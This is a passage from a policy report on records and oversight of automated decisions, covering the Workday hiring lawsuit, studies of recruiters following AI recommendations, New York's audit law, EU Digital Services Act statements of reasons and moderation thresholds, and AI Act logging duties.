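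- In June, she allowed claims under California law to proceed. Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.
- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on age claims, according to the timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

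None of these rulings finds that the tools discriminated.

### Who has the scores?

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also argued that for most of them there was "no evidence" that its AI had scored them.

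Workday may be right about many of them. By its count, the applicants who gave statements had applied to 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Applicants cannot tell which employers had switched one on.

For the 112, however, evidence is missing partly because of who controls the records. Workday hosts the applications, and it told Lin in 2025 that it could look up an applicant's label if the employer agreed. The plaintiffs asked for the employers' applicant data, but in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to hand it over, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data from its customers on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, add that some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler could only encourage the parties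 to work together. A similar gap arose between SCHUFA and the German lender.

She also let Workday withhold the data from its bias tests. Attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

In its November filings, Workday makes its own comparison between employers that used the features and employers that did not. Applicants to both described the same outcomes, rejection or silence. This is weak evidence, because most job applications end that way. Suppose employers without the features interview 6 applicants in 100 and employers with them interview 3. The features might have halved applicants' chances of an interview, yet nearly everyone in both groups would report rejection or silence.

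The plaintiffs' evidence also has gaps. According to Workday, their expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and the expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation dates could stand in for age. On March 9, 2027, she will hear Workday's request, along with the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of much larger groups.

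### Choosing candidates with a biased AI

Mobley's case depends partly on whether a label such as "low" changes what recruiters do. The question matters beyond this lawsuit because many rules, including the EU's AI Act, rely on people to catch an AI's mistakes.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested it with 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two belonged to one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and they discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

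Participants chose without AI in the first round. In the next three, they saw recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés. These were the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner:

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people favoured white candidates |
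|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices matched that bias almost exactly. When the AI recommended only one group, people went against it in about one choice in ten. The no-AI round always came first, so practice might have affected the comparison, but balanced recommendations, which came later, produced the same rate as no AI.

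Participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant could still be influenced by them. Their choices shifted by only about 4 percentage points when a one-sided AI agreed with common stereotypes about race and status, but by about 49 points when it contradicted them. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an employer can't measure a recruiter's independence by asking her about it.

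The experiment is better evidence of influence than of automation bias. The qualified candidates were equally good, so someone who used the AI to break a tie was not ignoring any evidence. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the study did not test whether people would follow an obviously bad recommendation. But breaking ties this way produced a large racial difference, and an inspector looking at any single choice would have found it reasonable.

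AI influence on hiring can also be useful. In two experiments reported in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. Some of the gain may have come from the applicants' interview answers rather than from the AI's ratings. A recruiter who usually agrees with a good tool may be doing her job well.

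### Recruiters who feel in control

The people in Wilson's experiment were making hypothetical hiring decisions. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who had used generative AI in real hiring. Most felt that they alone made the decisions.

Their descriptions of their work were less reassuring. One recruiter said she "almost blindly" advanced the 15% of candidates that an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did what she told it. She was responsible, for much the same reason that Judge McMahon held the government responsible for ChatGPT's labels, but people can be fully responsible for choices they barely influenced.

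Another recruiter said that his team did not use AI for any "real decisions". He also said that Gemini, Google's AI model, turned conversations with hiring managers into interview questions and scoring guides that needed little further work. A third recruiter put AI summaries of interviews in the file for the hiring manager. Full transcripts existed, but he said people very rarely checked them.

These interviews cannot show how many hiring decisions the AI changed. The researchers wrote to 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, who may not be typical recruiters. The study is more useful for showing where AI can influence hiring. For example, a scoring guide affects every candidate without recommending any of them, so its effect would not appear in a log of accepted and rejected recommendations.

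### What a 95% agreement rate means

Suppose a recruiter named Priya reviews 100 applications, and an AI recommends "interview" or "reject" for each one. She agrees with it 95 times. A log records every recommendation, every decision, and the time of each.

Priya's log would show 95 agreements with the AI regardless of how many decisions its advice changed. The advice may have changed nothing if she would have agreed 95 times without seeing it, but it changed at least 15 decisions if she would have agreed only 80 times.

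Fifteen is the minimum number of decisions the tool changed, because advice can also lead people to disagree with it. Priya might distrust the tool and reject a few applicants because it recommended them. If the advice turned 5 of her decisions from agreement to disagreement, it must have turned 20 others the opposite way to raise the number of agreements from 80 to 95, so it would have changed 25 decisions. The two agreement rates show only the difference between these effects.

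Even an employer that knew both rates could not tell a particular applicant whether he would have been interviewed without the AI. If the AI never pushed Priya away from its own recommendation, and the same proportions hold among the people she rejected, then she would have interviewed 15 of every 95 applicants she rejected in agreement with the AI if she had decided alone. Each of the 95 therefore has about a 16% chance of having been rejected because of the AI. If every applicant had to prove separately that the AI probably made the difference, all 95 would lose, including the 15 for whom it did.

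So it matters whether Workday's applicants can sue together. Under Lin's 2025 order, applicants who want the court to stop a discriminatory practice need to show that they had to compete on unequal terms and that they intend to apply through Workday again, but not that they would have got the job. Their qualifications could matter more if they seek damages.

### Finding out what the recruiter would have done

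The employer can ask Priya to record her own view first. She reads an application, enters "interview" or "reject", and only then sees the AI's recommendation and makes a final decision. The record now shows each time she changed her mind and in which direction.

Asking reviewers to record a first view before they see the AI's recommendation takes longer, and employers often buy these tools to save time. They could reduce the work by asking for a first view only in a random sample of cases. The records may also understate the AI's normal influence, because people who have committed to an answer tend to defend it. The records could instead overstate it, if reviewers learn to enter a hasty first view because they know they can correct it later. Employers may also dislike creating evidence that an applicant's lawyer could demand.

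Another method is to have the software make a recommendation for every application but hide one in ten at random. Priya works normally on the other nine. If her decisions match 95% of the recommendations she sees and 80% of the hidden ones, the 15-point difference is a fair estimate of the AI's net effect. The estimate is an average, so it doesn't identify which decisions changed. It also requires many cases. With 100 hidden recommendations, the 80% figure would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and with 1,000 it would be about 2.5.

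Withholding advice also means treating applicants differently by chance. If the tool is good, applicants whose recommendations are hidden lose its benefit, and if it is biased, the other applicants are harmed. An employer that doesn't yet know which is true has a reasonable case for a short trial.

Courts have already allowed this kind of experiment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge making bail decisions received a computerised risk assessment in randomly selected cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the assessments had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. People don't follow every system as closely as Wilson's participants did, and Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people strengthen or weaken an AI's bias.

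Both methods assume that Priya can still judge applicants independently. After a year with the tool, she may have come to prefer the applicants it recommends. Her unaided agreement with it could rise from 80% to 90%, and the AI's measured effect would shrink even though its real influence had grown. Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills. An employer would therefore do best to measure unaided judgments before introducing the tool.

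Neither method works if the AI removes applications before Priya sees them. If she receives 100 out of 1,000, she has no opinion about the other 900. The employer could mix some rejected applications into her pile without marking them and count how many she wants to interview. Similarly, the bank could have helped the customer whose job contract never reached the loan officer by occasionally giving its officers complete files.

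An outside auditor can't rearrange Priya's work but could use the cut-off test from credit scoring. If labels such as "fair" and "good" are based on a numerical score, the auditor can check whether interview rates jump at the score that separates them, provided the employer has kept the scores.

### California's four-year rule

Since October 1, 2025, California has required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years, together with job applications and other personnel records. The earlier retention period was two years. The requirement comes from regulations adopted by the Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's rules against job discrimination.

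The regulations cover software that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so an employer can't avoid them by having a recruiter approve every rejection. The data include the applicant information entered into the system, its results, and any data used to customise it for that employer. A "low" label from Candidate Skills Match should therefore still exist when an applicant sues three years later. It isn't clear that any brokerage rule would have preserved the fund ranking.

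But the duty applies only to data that already exist. Employers don't have to record a recruiter's first view, withhold recommendations or keep a working copy of the model. Priya's employer could comply fully and hand over four years of logs showing 95% agreement. The regulations also don't require employers to tell applicants that they use such software, so an applicant may never think to ask for the data.

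The regulations encourage testing for bias by making such tests, or their absence, relevant to discrimination claims. Beeler's ruling complicates this incentive. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. A company can then disclose only the results that help its defence, although disclosing some tests may force it to reveal related ones.

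### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, was meant to expose bias in automated hiring tools before anyone sued. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

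The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require an audit for age or disability, two of the grounds in Mobley's case. The ratios don't show how closely recruiters follow the tool's recommendations.

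Yet the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets the standard. Priya's employer could say that she considers each application and that the tool is only one factor, and no one could disprove this from her log.

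Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them.

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in the first two years. Applicants may not know when software has ranked them, and experts told Reuters journalist Wiessner (2026) that this might also be one reason so few people have sued over these tools.

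## Content moderation: reasons for removals and the posts never acted on

Users of online platforms in the European Union have a right to more information than job applicants in New York. If a platform removes, hides or demotes a user's post for breaking the law or the platform's own rules, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to send the user a statement of reasons, even if the user doesn't ask for one. Platforms now issue several billion of these statements a year. This duty avoids the main weakness of the brokerage rules because it is triggered by the decision itself and requires platforms to disclose automation.

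### What a statement contains

In a statement of reasons, the company has to tell the user what it did, which facts it relied on, whether it used automation, which law or rule the post broke, and how to appeal. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026).

Platforms also submit each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early study, called the database "revolutionary", because earlier reports had given only totals for six months or more. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists what a platform enters, including:

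| Entry | What the platform can enter |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal, demotion, age limit, account suspension and others |
| Facts relied on | Up to 5,000 characters of text |
| Ground | Illegal, or against the platform's terms, with an explanation |
| Source | A user's notice, a notice from an approved expert body, or the platform's own initiative |
| Automated detection | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not automated |

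The two entries on automation cover detection and the decision separately, so if software finds a post and an employee decides to remove it, the company enters "yes" for the first and "not automated" for the second. "Partially automated" could describe an employee who studied the post for ten minutes or one who approved the software's decision in two seconds, so it leaves the same doubt as the recruiter's 95% agreement rate.

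No field in the database holds the software's score for the post, the score needed for removal, or the model version. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, points out that the database exists to provide transparency at scale and must exclude personal data. The public therefore doesn't see the post. The post's author can judge whether the stated reason fits, but a researcher reading the database usually can't.

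In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, about 21 million a day. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

### Comparing the database with the platforms' own reports

Large platforms must also publish moderation totals twice a year, so outsiders can check these totals against the platforms' statements. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did this for the second half of 2025, using all 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms. The table gives their counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, and its two columns should match.

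| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it entered in the database. The comparison can't show which figure is right, and some platforms followed different procedures for reporting actions and for entering them in the database.

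Some statements also arrived late. X's median delay was 31 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat usually submitted theirs on the day of the decision. X submitted no statements on 52 days of the six months, and TikTok submitted none on 36.

The entries on automation were among the least reliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had described the same mismatch before the Commission standardised the reports in July 2025, so the common templates did not fix it. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. The Commission's figure of 43% is therefore probably too low.

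On December 2, 2026, the Commission discussed such inconsistencies with the platforms and national regulators. Its account, *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026), reports a general willingness to cooperate but no deadline for correcting the data.

### One threshold and a million posts

Even a complete and up-to-date database would leave out some of the most important outcomes. Suppose users upload a million posts and 10,000 of them break the rules. A classifier, software that sorts items into categories, scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. The platform removes every post that scores above a threshold.

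The classifier catches 9,000 of the posts that break the rules (90%) and wrongly flags 4,950 of the other 990,000 (0.5%). The platform removes all 13,950 posts and sends a statement for each, but about 35% of them broke no rule.

The other 1,000 rule-breaking posts stay up. Because the platform didn't restrict them, it doesn't have to issue a statement for them, and the database has no entry for them. A reader could study all 13,950 statements without learning how many posts the classifier missed.

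Now suppose the platform moves the threshold:

| Threshold | Share caught | Share wrongly flagged | Correct removals | Mistaken removals | Statements | Missed posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 1,980 | 9,980 | 2,000 |
| Original | 90% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 13,950 | 1,000 |
| Lower | 95% | 1.5% | 9,500 | 14,850 | 24,350 | 500 |

Raising the threshold changes the outcome for 3,970 posts, and lowering it changes the outcome for 10,400. An employee could do either by editing one number. The statements explaining removals could use the same wording before and after the change and still be accurate, but none would mention the threshold. A user might be told that her post broke the harassment rule when an identical post had stayed up a week earlier under the same rule.

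Raising the threshold prevents about three wrongful removals for every additional rule-breaking post it leaves up. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for mild insults but unacceptable for death threats, so choosing the threshold is a policy decision, much like wording the rule. Users can read the rule but usually can't find out the threshold. An analyst might notice that the number of statements fell from 13,950 to 9,980, but it would also fall if people behaved better or if the platform submitted its statements late.

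The platforms' reports include one measure of missed posts, recall, which is the share of rule-breaking posts that a classifier catches. Facebook reported a recall of 52%, according to Trujillo and colleagues, and an accuracy of 100%. Both can be true after rounding, because if only one post in a thousand breaks the rules, missing half of those lowers accuracy by just 0.05 percentage points. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content, so low that it may reflect an error or an unusual way of measuring. A company can't calculate recall from removals alone and also needs people to check posts that the classifier left up.

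### When someone reports a post

A platform's decision to leave a post up does produce a record if someone has reported the post. Users can contest the rejection of a notice of illegal content as well as a removal, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

Appeals Centre Europe, a private body in Dublin that reviews such disputes, examined more than 1,000 cases in which platforms had left up possible scams that people reported. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* reported in November 2026 that the centre found 86% broke the platforms' rules. People who pursue a rejected report this far probably have unusually strong cases, so the rate for all rejected reports is likely to be lower. But the finding shows that platforms sometimes leave harmful posts up even after people report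 them.

Reporting a post has also been needlessly hard. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made promises by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, legally binding. Users will be able to reach the reporting form within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to comply. Easier reporting should lead to recorded decisions on some posts that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. It will help less with posts in closed groups whose members approve of them, or with scams whose victims don't yet know they have been deceived.

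### Douek's case for overseeing the system

Before the DSA took effect, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that lawmakers should concentrate on decisions that companies make "upstream of any individual case". She called the usual picture of moderation misleading and incomplete. Most regulators and scholars, she wrote, imagine a kind of online court in which moderators apply rules to one post after another. People who hold this picture try to make platforms accountable by giving users more of the rights they would have in court.

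For example, a reviewer who restores one wrongly removed post corrects one of the 4,950 mistakes the threshold produces, but doesn't learn whether 4,950 is too many. Every threshold in the table produces some mistakes, so someone has to decide how many wrongful removals are acceptable to catch another threat. A court-style review of one post never addresses that question, because the reviewer doesn't hear from both the user who lost the post and the person it might have harmed.

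Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that she doubts earlier scholars were as preoccupied with individual cases as Douek says. Their dispute is more about the history of the field than the merits of supervising systems.

A better reply to Douek is that people who lose a post or an account want it back. An audit would not restore posts one by one, but a statement of reasons tells users what to contest. By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the DSA began to apply. The platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission.

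Users who lose an internal appeal can go to one of eleven certified outside bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Appeals Centre Europe alone received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. Its reviewers could inspect the content in nearly 5,000 of the cases it decided, and they overturned the platform's decision in 74% of those, up from 59% in its previous report, according to EconoTimes.

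These percentages don't measure how often platforms are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Suppose that appeals come from one in five of the 4,950 users whose posts were wrongly removed, and from one in twenty of the 9,000 whose posts broke the rules. The platform receives 990 good appeals and 450 bad ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 69% of them, although only 35% of its removals were mistaken. It also leaves 3,960 mistakes in place because nobody appealed them.

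The outside bodies' rulings aren't binding, and Appeals Centre Europe has little information on whether platforms carry them out. An external study for the Commission, published in November 2026, identifies five problem areas, including the exchange of case information between platforms and these bodies. Platforms pay the bodies' fees whoever wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the fees reward bodies for deciding many cases quickly instead of deciding them well.

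Appeals can still help with Douek's problem if someone counts them. A platform that reversed half of the appealed decisions under one rule and a tenth under another would have good reason to examine the classifier for the first rule. But most appeals come from people whose posts the platform removed. A platform that adjusted its removal thresholds only in response to appeals would keep raising them, and the number of violating posts it missed would grow with few people complaining.

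### A demotion that X did not disclose

Users can appeal only if they know a platform has acted. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam with about 20,000 followers on X, criticised a proposed EU law on detecting child sexual abuse material. Other users told him they had trouble finding his account. X had dropped it from its search suggestions, a form of "shadow banning", or restricting users without telling them.

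Mekić asked X what had happened. About a month later, X sent a general description of its automated systems for detecting child exploitation, without confirming that it had restricted him. In January 2024 its lawyers admitted that his posts about the law had triggered a restriction, which X had lifted after an internal review. The classifier had apparently flagged his criticism of a law about abuse material as abuse material.

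Mekić sued without a lawyer under the EU's small claims procedure. X argued that appearing in search was not an essential part of its service, and that Article 17 did not cover the restriction. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court rejected both arguments (Leerssen 2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*). It also rejected X's complaint that explaining so many restrictions would be a disproportionate burden. Mekić won $1.87, his subscription fee for the period of the restriction. The court did not order X to explain the restriction, because Mekić had received an explanation during the lawsuit.

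Mekić had also asked for the personal data X held about him. X gave him about 10% of it and withheld the rest, citing company secrets. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an appeal court ordered X to hand over all of it or pay €4,000 a day. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), much of the withheld data was in internal moderation notes. Those notes may explain the restriction better than any statement of reasons would have. As with the credit agencies, trade secrecy did not justify a blanket refusal, but Mekić needed two and a half years to establish that.

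He could at least test his suspicion by searching for his own name. Leerssen points out that users can't run a similar test when a platform demotes their posts in other people's feeds, because a post's audience varies for many reasons. These users would struggle to prove the demotion in court, and Leerssen thinks they need help from regulators, auditors and researchers.

Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objected that the DSA had in effect outlawed shadow banning (secretly demoting users), which had helped platforms deal with trolls for years. A troll who learns of the restriction can open a new account. Article 17 makes only limited exceptions to the duty to explain restrictions, including one for deceptive commercial content. Leerssen accepts that explanations could help spammers evade moderation, but considers this worry mostly theoretical while platforms disclose so little. A platform can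 also tell a troll that it demoted his post for harassment without revealing the score threshold it used.

### Ranking without a restriction

Most posts that few people see have not been demoted for breaking a rule. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what appears in a feed, may place a post low because it predicts that few people will enjoy it. Article 17 doesn't apply in that case, because the platform hasn't restricted the post for being illegal or against its terms. The author loses the same readers as they would from a penalty, and can't tell which happened.

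Data protection law might fill part of this gap. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in September 2026 that a recommender system's choice of content may be a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, the article at issue in the SCHUFA case. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) especially mention choices that can have serious consequences for individuals. The wording seems mainly about people who see the content, such as someone whose feed fills with posts about self-harm, and it is less clear whether it would help an author whose posts nobody sees. But an author has won before under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Leerssen reports that Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, received €27,279 because Meta had wrongly restricted his visibility without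 telling him.

### Risk reports, audits and researchers

The DSA also contains the kind of oversight Douek wanted. Platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks from their algorithms. They must also pay for independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services these rules cover.

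Unlike a statement, these tools let a regulator or auditor ask how the company chose a threshold. The public gets less specific information. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, warn that the reports are legalistic and don't establish whether companies keep their users safe. TikTok, for example, reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Like a count of removals, this figure omits what the software missed, so it is unclear whether TikTok labelled all the AI-generated video on its platform or a small part of it.

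Auditors have been willing to criticise the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting found for the second year running that Pornhub was failing to protect minors, and rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing to verify ages across its site. Pornhub still refused, and the auditor could not punish it because only the Commission has that power.

Researchers can look for the missed posts themselves. In the example, 986,050 posts stay up and 1,000 of them break the rules, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten violations. That is enough for a rough estimate, but someone has to read all 10,000 posts. Researchers would probably find more violations for the same effort by reading posts that scored just below the threshold, but they would need the platform's scores.

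Researchers may have to sue to get even public data. In February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give researchers data on the reach of posts about Hungary's election, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026). With such data, researchers can compare the audiences of similar accounts and find patterns of demotion that no single author could prove. The Commission has separately fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA's transparency rules. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X is challenging the fine and that the US government has said it will join the case on X's side.

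Language models make access to the system itself more important. Meta said in January 2025 that it had started using them to get a second opinion on some posts before acting. That May it said it was also using them to take posts out of human reviewers' queues when confidence was high that the posts broke no rules. Those posts stay up without any employee seeing them, and a decision to do nothing requires no statement of reasons.

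The instructions given to a language model can also act as a threshold. If a company changes "remove insults" to "remove severe insults", it may alter thousands of outcomes without changing its published rules. An auditor could run both versions on the same sample of posts and count the differences if the company had kept the old instructions and the model that used them.

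## The EU AI Act: automatic logs for high-risk systems

The Digital Services Act makes platforms explain decisions they have already taken. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies earlier, requiring certain AI systems to write a log while they run, whether or not anyone sends a message about the result.

The duty applies to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The others have uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, credit, education and policing. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If an employer in Lyon bought Workday's software, Workday would be the provider and the employer the deployer.

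### What the log must contain

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help someone notice when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, or help the deployer monitor it in use.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, is the only use for which the Act lists what logs must contain. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires them to record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list omits faces the system failed to match, much as the moderation database omits posts a classifier missed.

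Credit and hiring systems have no such minimum. Mahale (2026) concludes in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that a provider can log enough for Article 12's purposes and still be unable to say which step determined a contested decision. Suppose a bank's log shows that its credit model ran at 9:00, scored 412 applications and reported no errors. This log would help the bank notice a breakdown, but a refused applicant could not find her own score in it.

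Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, unless other laws set a different period. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Both articles cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls. If a hiring tool calls a language model that another company runs, each company may hold only part of the trace.

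The provider must keep the technical documentation, which describes the system's design and testing, for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months. In Chappidi and colleagues' terms, the documentation is a record about the system and the logs are records from it. Six months is short for a dispute, given that California employers must keep hiring data for four years and OQ's case against SCHUFA took seven. A national authority can demand the logs if it gives its reasons, but the company may have deleted them before the authority has a reason to ask.

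### Human oversight and the right to an explanation

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something they should stay aware of, but sets no test of whether they resist it. Outside biometric identification, the Act doesn't expressly require a record of who reviewed an output or how often reviewers overruled the system. A recruiter using a fully compliant system could follow the AI as closely as the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment did.

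Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to have the deployer explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

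This right could be a real improvement for the bank customer whose job contract an AI filtered out of her file. If the filter counted as high-risk, the bank would have to tell her that software had chosen which documents the loan officer saw. It would not have to explain why the software rated her contract as irrelevant because, as Mahale notes, the right does not cover how the system produced its output. The provider usually knows most about that, but it has no obligation to her under this article.

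### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. On July 8, 2026, the EU postponed many of them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of the Digital Omnibus package, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provisions | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 6, 12, 14, 19 and 26 for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
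| The same articles for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 86 | August 2, 2026, but its practical effect is disputed |

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption depends on when the provider first sold that type and model. If a hiring tool first went on sale in November 2027 and its design had not changed significantly, a private employer could buy it in 2030 and the Act would not require any logs. AI companies update their products often, so many of them will probably lose the exemption before then.

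Mahale argues that people have had a right to an explanation under Article 86 since August 2026, while nobody yet has a duty to keep the logs that could support one. The right probably has no effect yet, because it concerns high-risk systems and the article that defines them doesn't apply until December 2027. Read literally, the exemption for existing systems also frees their deployers from the whole Act, including Article 86. A court might still agree with Mahale, because the legislators postponed three sections of the Act but did not postpone Article 86. Even then, few people would know to ask for an explanation, because the legislators also postponed the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them.

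### A CV summariser and a file sorter

A system with an Annex III use can still escape the high-risk duties. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
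- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that Annex III covers

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, economic situation or performance at work. A lawyer quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* warned that this "matters enormously" for hiring and credit systems.

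The exemption for preparatory tasks could remove much of what the Act would otherwise cover, since most intermediate judgments prepare for someone else's decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit the exemption. Under the draft, a provider can't exempt a system just by requiring a person to approve its results, or by splitting it into modules that look harmless on their own. A preparatory function stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" the examination of an individual case. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and has apparently not finalised it, and even the final version will not bind courts.

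Small differences in design could change the result for a CV summariser or a file sorter:

| Tool | What the employee receives | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| CV extractor | Every job title, date and qualification, in fixed fields | Exempt |
| CV summariser | Five lines on what the tool considers most relevant | High-risk, but arguable |
| CV summariser with a verdict | The same lines, plus "reliable, with leadership potential" | High-risk, because it profiles |
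| File sorter that labels | Every document, in a labelled folder | Exempt |
| File sorter that selects | Only the documents it rates as relevant | High-risk if sold for credit assessment |

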